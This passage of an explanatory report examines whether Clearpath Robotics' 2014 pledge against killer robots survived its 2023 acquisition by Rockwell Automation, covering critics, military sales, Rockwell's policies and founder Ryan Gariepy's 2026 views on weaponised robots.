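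In June 2026 the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of companies that it says support China's military (Stan, 2026, *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*). The listing is an accusation by a rival government and does not show that Unitree armed a robot or helped anyone do so. Unitree did not answer Kharon's questions, but its silence is weak evidence, because rules that China introduced in March 2025 restrict what companies can disclose about the army. Kharon reports that US Marines have also armed a Unitree robot, fitting it with a rocket launcher and testing it in November 2023.

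### Critics of Clearpath, and critics of military research

The most direct attack on Clearpath is *We need to talk about ROSM, RTK, WMI, GVSC, Weaponization*, a post on the ROS community's forum. Its author claimed that Clearpath had already broken the 2022 letter because its dual-use robots and software supported weaponisation, and cited Army work in which Huskies and Warthogs helped to develop software for robotic combat vehicles. The author also had a personal grievance, because other ROS users had objected to a toy gel gun on the author's Unitree robot dog while some of them, the author said, were contributing code to military robots.

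The accusation that Clearpath broke its promise is not proven. The signatories promised not to help others weaponise *their* robots and software. An army that tests its own driving software on a Husky and then moves that software to an armed vehicle has not weaponised the Husky. Clearpath would have violated the wording of the pledge if it had helped put its own software into the armed vehicle, but the post does not show that. The complaint about double standards is stronger, because the signatories singled out people with "makeshift" armed robots for blame and said they took no issue with the technologies armies already had.

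Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace organisation, hosted a 2018 talk by Clearpath's Gariepy in Waterloo at an event called "Make Cool Stuff (Not Weapons)", Communitech reported.

Other critics object to military research in general. P. W. Singer, an American writer on warfare, told KCUR (2014), a Kansas City radio station, that scientists too often "kid themselves" that they have nothing to do with war because they don't work directly on weapons. He mentioned a researcher with a Navy contract for a robot that played baseball, and asked how catching a fly ball might resemble intercepting a missile. His criticism does not fit Clearpath very well, since the company has always been open about its military customers.

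Kuipers goes further and refuses all military funding. He told Trinity News, a Dublin student newspaper, that the military funds some "virtuous research", but that his refusal is a testimony, which "has to be clear and visible to be useful". By that standard, Clearpath's position is muddled, because it condemns one kind of weapon while selling to the armies that might want it. Bryson replied to such purists in *Why I took military funding* (2016). She had taken military money to study cultural variation, and argued that if American planners had understood the subject better, they might have avoided mistakes that killed many Afghans and Iraqis. She and Kuipers agree that some military research does good, but disagree about whether that good outweighs the loss of a clear message. The Army's plan to use a Husky in medical research raises the same question.

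*Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) argues that companies developing AI for civilian use are morally responsible for the uses in conflict that they could reasonably foresee, but can reduce that responsibility by taking technically feasible precautions. Clearpath would struggle to argue that armed robots were unforeseeable after signing a letter about them. On this view, it has to show what precautions it took, and not just say that it doesn't control its buyers.

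### What a maker can still control

A company has the most control over its own labour. An army that wants a dependable armed vehicle needs modifications, spare parts and software fixes. Gariepy said in 2018 that such customers stayed away because they knew Clearpath would not help them. Withholding support can obstruct a weapons programme that runs for years, but it does little to stop someone who wants to mount a rifle on a single robot.

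Clearpath is also better placed than Unitree to vet its buyers. Unitree's Go2 costs about $1,600, so a long inquiry into each sale would hardly be worth the expense. The two military purchases from Clearpath with a known price each cost six figures, and the agencies dealt directly with the company, which gives it plenty of opportunity to ask questions. Righetti and Boulanin point to gene synthesis companies, which commonly make customers prove who they are and state what they want the product for. An army laboratory would easily pass the identity check, so the stated purpose matters more for Clearpath.

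Gariepy himself preferred to press for a law. A law can apply to a robot's second owner, or to a builder who never dealt with Clearpath. But the cheap parts he described to Fast Company would make such a law hard to enforce. In Waterloo he said autonomous weapons were as serious a threat as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and might be harder to control. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014. They agreed on some general principles in 2019 but remain widely divided over what to forbid.

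The two letters also ask for different laws. A treaty based on the 2014 definition would still let a soldier remotely fire a rifle mounted on a robot dog. The 2022 signatories asked policymakers to prohibit "misuse", and a government could easily exempt its own army from such a law.

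## What has become of the pledge since Rockwell Automation bought the company?

Rockwell Automation neither adopts nor renounces the pledge in its announcements of the purchase, its code of conduct or its human rights policy. Clearpath's website still lists posts about the campaign against killer robots. In 2025 the US Navy announced that it intended to buy a Clearpath robot directly from Rockwell. Gariepy, now Rockwell's vice-president of robotics, still objects to letting unreliable software decide whether to kill, but in an interview in April 2026 he called for controls and certification and did not repeat his call for a ban.

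### A purchase for the factory floor

Rockwell agreed to buy Clearpath on 5 September 2023 and completed the purchase on 2 October, using part of the money from selling its stake in PTC, a US software company. Robotics 24/7's *Rockwell Automation Agrees to Acquire Clearpath Robotics, OTTO Motors* cites press reports that Rockwell outbid competitors and paid up to US$600 million, depending on financial performance. Rockwell expected Clearpath to bring in about $90 million in revenue the following year.

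Rockwell bought Clearpath mainly for OTTO Motors, the division Clearpath had launched in 2015 to make robots that carry goods around factories and warehouses. When it announced the agreement, Rockwell Automation (2023) argued that moving parts between production lines was among the least efficient jobs in industry, and that OTTO's robots would work well with its own factory controllers. It cited a forecast that the market for such robots in manufacturing would grow by about 30% a year. In Control Design's *Rockwell Automation to add Otto Motors AMRs to its portfolio*, Pestoni, an executive at one of Clearpath's partner companies, said that many roboticists had started their careers with Clearpath's research robots, but that OTTO had probably motivated the purchase.

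Rockwell bought the research division as well. When the deal closed, Rockwell Automation (2023) announced that both divisions would report to its Intelligent Devices segment. A company profile at the end of that press release listed "military" among the research division's markets, along with mining, agriculture, aerospace and academia. Rockwell wrote nothing else about defence customers in the two press releases, and it didn't mention weapons or the pledge that limited what Clearpath would do for those customers. Companies seldom discuss a target's ethical commitments when they announce a takeover, so the omission is weak evidence of what Rockwell intended.

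### What could bind a new owner

The 2014 pledge was a public letter from a founder, with a statement from his company. Clearpath's sale to Rockwell did not in itself withdraw the pledge. But the letter was not a contract, and the people it addressed had not paid or signed anything, so they would have had great difficulty enforcing it in court even before the sale.

The founders could have held Rockwell to the promise by writing it into the purchase agreement, but Rockwell mentioned no such term when it announced the deal. Clearpath could also have put a restriction in its articles, the document that sets out what a company may do. Canadian law allows this, but Rockwell, as sole shareholder, could have voted the restriction away.

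In 2015, Gariepy told Morley that the commitment was a company policy. An internal policy is the easiest of all these devices for a new owner to drop, since managers can change it without telling anyone. Rockwell may also have kept it without saying so. The same uncertainty applies to the 2022 letter against weaponised robots, which Clearpath had signed only eleven months before the agreement.

A term in Clearpath's sales contracts would instead restrict the customer. Boston Dynamics has such a term, but it is unclear whether Clearpath does. Even if it did, Rockwell could waive the term for a customer it wanted to please.

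### Rockwell's policies

The obvious place for Rockwell to adopt the pledge would have been its code of conduct, which covers its directors and its subsidiaries' staff. Only the board can grant a waiver, and Rockwell says it has historically granted none. A rule in the code against autonomous weapons would have been harder to set aside than anything Clearpath wrote in 2014.

Rockwell Automation's code of conduct, *Expanding Human Possibility with Integrity* (August 2025 edition), has no rule like Clearpath's pledge against killer robots. It mentions weapons only to ban having them on company property, in company vehicles or on company business. It mentions government customers in warnings about gifts and bribes. It also requires staff to obey export laws, which can block a sale to a hostile government but may still allow the sale of an armed robot to a friendly one.

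Two passages could still matter to an employee with doubts. Blake Moret, the chairman and chief executive, writes that "we'd rather lose business than do business the wrong way", which resembles Clearpath's willingness in 2014 to give up future revenue. The code also tells staff to stop and seek advice if they cannot say they could defend a decision publicly. An engineer asked by an army to put a gun on a Husky might well stop at that point, given Clearpath's promise. But the engineer's manager or a company lawyer could decide that arming an ally was defensible, and the code has no rule for settling the disagreement.

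Rockwell approved a separate human rights policy on 24 July 2026. Rockwell Automation's *Global Human Rights Policy* (2026) lists six areas where the company sees the greatest risk: child and forced labour, discrimination, the right to organise, working conditions, data privacy, and health and safety. The policy does not mention weapons, military customers or the pledge.

The policy is broad enough to cover them anyway, because in it Rockwell promises to identify and address harm to human rights that it may cause or contribute to, even indirectly, through its business relationships. A killing by an armed Clearpath robot could plausibly count. The policy also lets outsiders report concerns to Rockwell's Office of the Ombuds, which reports to the board and promises to address every report. A campaigner who found a Husky with a rifle on it could therefore complain to that office, whereas the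 2014 letter provided nowhere to complain. The complaint would have to be about human rights, though, because Rockwell has not made the pledge part of the policy.

Rockwell Automation's *Ethics and Compliance* page lists nine policies, including ones on corruption, trade, suppliers and modern slavery. None has a title about weapons or what customers may do with the company's products.

### The posts on Clearpath's website

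In July 2026 Clearpath's website, which now carries Rockwell's name and copyright notice, still listed two posts about Clearpath's opposition to autonomous weapons. One, from October 2014, covers Gariepy's speech at the UN and mentions the statement of 13 August 2014 in support of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The other, from August 2017, announces that Clearpath's founder had signed an open letter for a ban on autonomous weapons.

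The posts show what Clearpath said in 2014 and 2017, but their presence in the archive does not establish that Rockwell holds its staff to the pledge. Rockwell could easily have deleted them if it wanted to hide the pledge, but they may have stayed up without anyone deciding to keep them, since the same site carries years of product news and customer stories.

### Military sales under Rockwell

Clearpath continued to do military business after Rockwell bought it. The DRDC contract began before the takeover and ended after it, and the Husky that ARL sought in August 2023 was due about three months after the deal closed. If that sale went ahead on schedule, Clearpath probably delivered the robot as a Rockwell subsidiary.

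The clearest evidence of business begun under the new owner is a notice from the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific, a Navy technology centre in San Diego. On 5 August 2025 the centre announced that it intended to order a Husky A300, a recent version of the robot, without competition. The Department of the Navy's *Notice of Intent to Sole Source Award to Rockwell Automation, Inc* (2025), number N66001-25-Q-6336, names Rockwell in Milwaukee as both manufacturer and supplier, whereas earlier American notices had named Clearpath.

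The Navy wanted one robot with a faster computer, a graphics processor and a heavy-duty camera that can turn, tilt, zoom and see at long range in infrared. It also wanted a remote introduction to starting up the robot. The notice gave other firms until 11 August to respond and did not state a price or purpose. Like most of the earlier notices, it records only an intention to buy.

The equipment would suit a robot that patrols or inspects a site, but it would suit ordinary navigation research just as well. The graphics processor could run software that recognises objects in the camera's pictures. Nothing on the list is a weapon or a mount for one. If the Navy wanted the robot for surveillance, the 2014 letter would allow the sale as reconnaissance. The order resembles those Clearpath took when it was independent, and it is no evidence that Rockwell has loosened or tightened the rules.

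### Gariepy's view in 2026

Gariepy gave his fullest recent comments on military robots in an interview with Scott, a reporter for the Canadian technology news site BetaKit. Scott read him the 2014 letter's call for a ban and asked where he stood now.

Gariepy answered that he supported military robots for logistics, search and rescue, reconnaissance and training. He extended this to "even weaponized robots, to some degree", provided there were reasonable controls and certifications on their use. He did not say that Clearpath or Rockwell would make them.

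Most of this fits the 2014 letter, which listed the same uses except training and did not rule out armed robots under human control. It is a retreat only from his broader remark to Robohub that nobody should build lethal weapons systems, and only if he meant that literally.

His reasons are also familiar. He told Scott that people had dismissed warnings ten years ago that AI would make unpredictable mistakes, and that everybody now knows it does. He asked if an AI that can miscite an article should be deciding whether to use lethal force. The comparison is loose, because software trained to recognise tanks does not fail in the same ways as a chatbot that invents a reference. It is a better argument against the use of language models themselves, which he opposed separately.

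Scott asked about the dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, an American AI company that had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Speaking "on a personal note", Gariepy agreed that this kind of technology should not be a key component of autonomous weapons, and said that using a language model for targeting decisions was "not the best way forward". He suspected that Anthropic's staff knew things about their models that outsiders did not. These objections apply to one type of software and would not rule out a weapon that chose its targets by a more predictable method.

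He took up accountability in 2017, and it has since become more prominent in his argument. He told Scott that a human must be accountable "at some point", so that nobody could blame a war crime on the system. He wanted accountability to stay with the military, which he considered the most experienced in using force proportionately, and did not want people to push it onto "some engineer who wrote some code 10 years ago".

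This is a weaker condition than the 2014 letter's test of who makes the final decision. In 2017, Gariepy raised the case of a person who releases a weapon to pursue a target for a set time. That person could be fully accountable for the result even if the machine chose when to fire. If thoroughly tested, such a weapon could satisfy what he asked for in 2026 and still arguably fail the 2014 test.

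Scott asked Gariepy where to draw the line on lethal force. Gariepy replied that people use the question as "a political football", and that what matters most is a chain of accountability, certification, understanding and testing. He neither repeated the 2014 test nor withdrew it. BetaKit edited the interview for length, so he may have said more. In the published version, he answered a direct question about a ban with conditions for use. Certification makes little sense for a weapon that nobody may build, so either he meant only weapons under human control or his position on a ban has softened.

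When Clearpath made its pledge in 2014, it acted as though the people who build robots share responsibility for what armies do with them. If responsibility belongs with the military, a manufacturer has less reason to turn down a customer. Both can be responsible, the soldier for an attack and the engineer for agreeing to build the weapon, but in the interview Gariepy stressed only the soldier's responsibility.

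The 2022 letter is harder to reconcile with Gariepy's support for weaponised robots, because it also covers remotely fired guns. But its promise applies only to the signatories' own robots, so he can support a defence contractor's purpose-built armed vehicle without contradicting it. If the letter covers wheeled robots at all, he would contradict it by supporting a gun on Clearpath's Husky.

Scott introduced Gariepy as a Rockwell vice-president, but Gariepy did not claim to speak for the company. Rockwell's code forbids staff to speak publicly on its behalf without authorisation, and he gave no indication that he had it. The interview is good evidence of what one influential employee thinks, but it is not a statement of Rockwell's policy. Gariepy had preferred to decide hard cases as they arose, but he no longer runs an independent company whose policy he could set.

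### Canadian defence and factory logistics

Gariepy also wants Canada to use more robots in defence. He told Scott he was glad that Canada's new Defence Industrial Strategy identified robotics as a "sovereign capability", meaning something a country wants to be able to provide for itself. He argued that Canada needs machines that let a few soldiers do more, because it has a small military and a vast, hostile Arctic. He suggested that Canada could learn from Ukraine as a partner, since he said it had "basically retooled their entire economy around building drones".

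None of this requires autonomous weapons, and moving supplies across the Arctic is the kind of work Clearpath favoured in its 2014 letter. But many of Ukraine's drones are weapons, and a government that treats robotics as part of its defence industry is likely to ask for some armed machines. Gariepy has a professional interest in the matter, since he chairs the Canadian Robotics Council and wants the country's robot industry to grow. He told the University of Waterloo that Canadian developers should consider how to contribute to "the security of our nation" as well as its economy.

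It is uncertain how much of this business Clearpath would get. The company still makes its robots in Ontario, and Rockwell has set up a robotics centre in Waterloo. Clearpath qualifies if Canada mainly wants factories and engineers on its own soil, but its American owner is a drawback if Canada wants suppliers that no foreign company controls.

Rockwell's own investments suggest a focus on factories. In October 2025 it began making OTTO robots at its Milwaukee headquarters while keeping production in Ontario, according to Rockwell Automation's *First Autonomous Mobile Robots Roll Off the Line*. In November 2026 it agreed to buy AGILOX, an Austrian maker of self-driving forklifts with more than 250 employees and over 2,500 robots in use. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Rockwell Automation to buy Austrian robot maker AGILOX* that the purchase would more than double Rockwell's mobile robot business.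 AGILOX serves car makers, logistics firms, and food and drug companies. If regulators approve the deal, which Rockwell expects to close in early 2027, AGILOX will join the same segment as Clearpath.

A company that builds its robot business around such customers has little to gain from arming a Husky and could embarrass itself with them. This commercial restraint on Rockwell is probably stronger at present than a letter it did not write, but it would weaken if defence orders for robots became large enough to rival orders for forklifts. Rockwell could also sell the research division to a company that already makes weapons.
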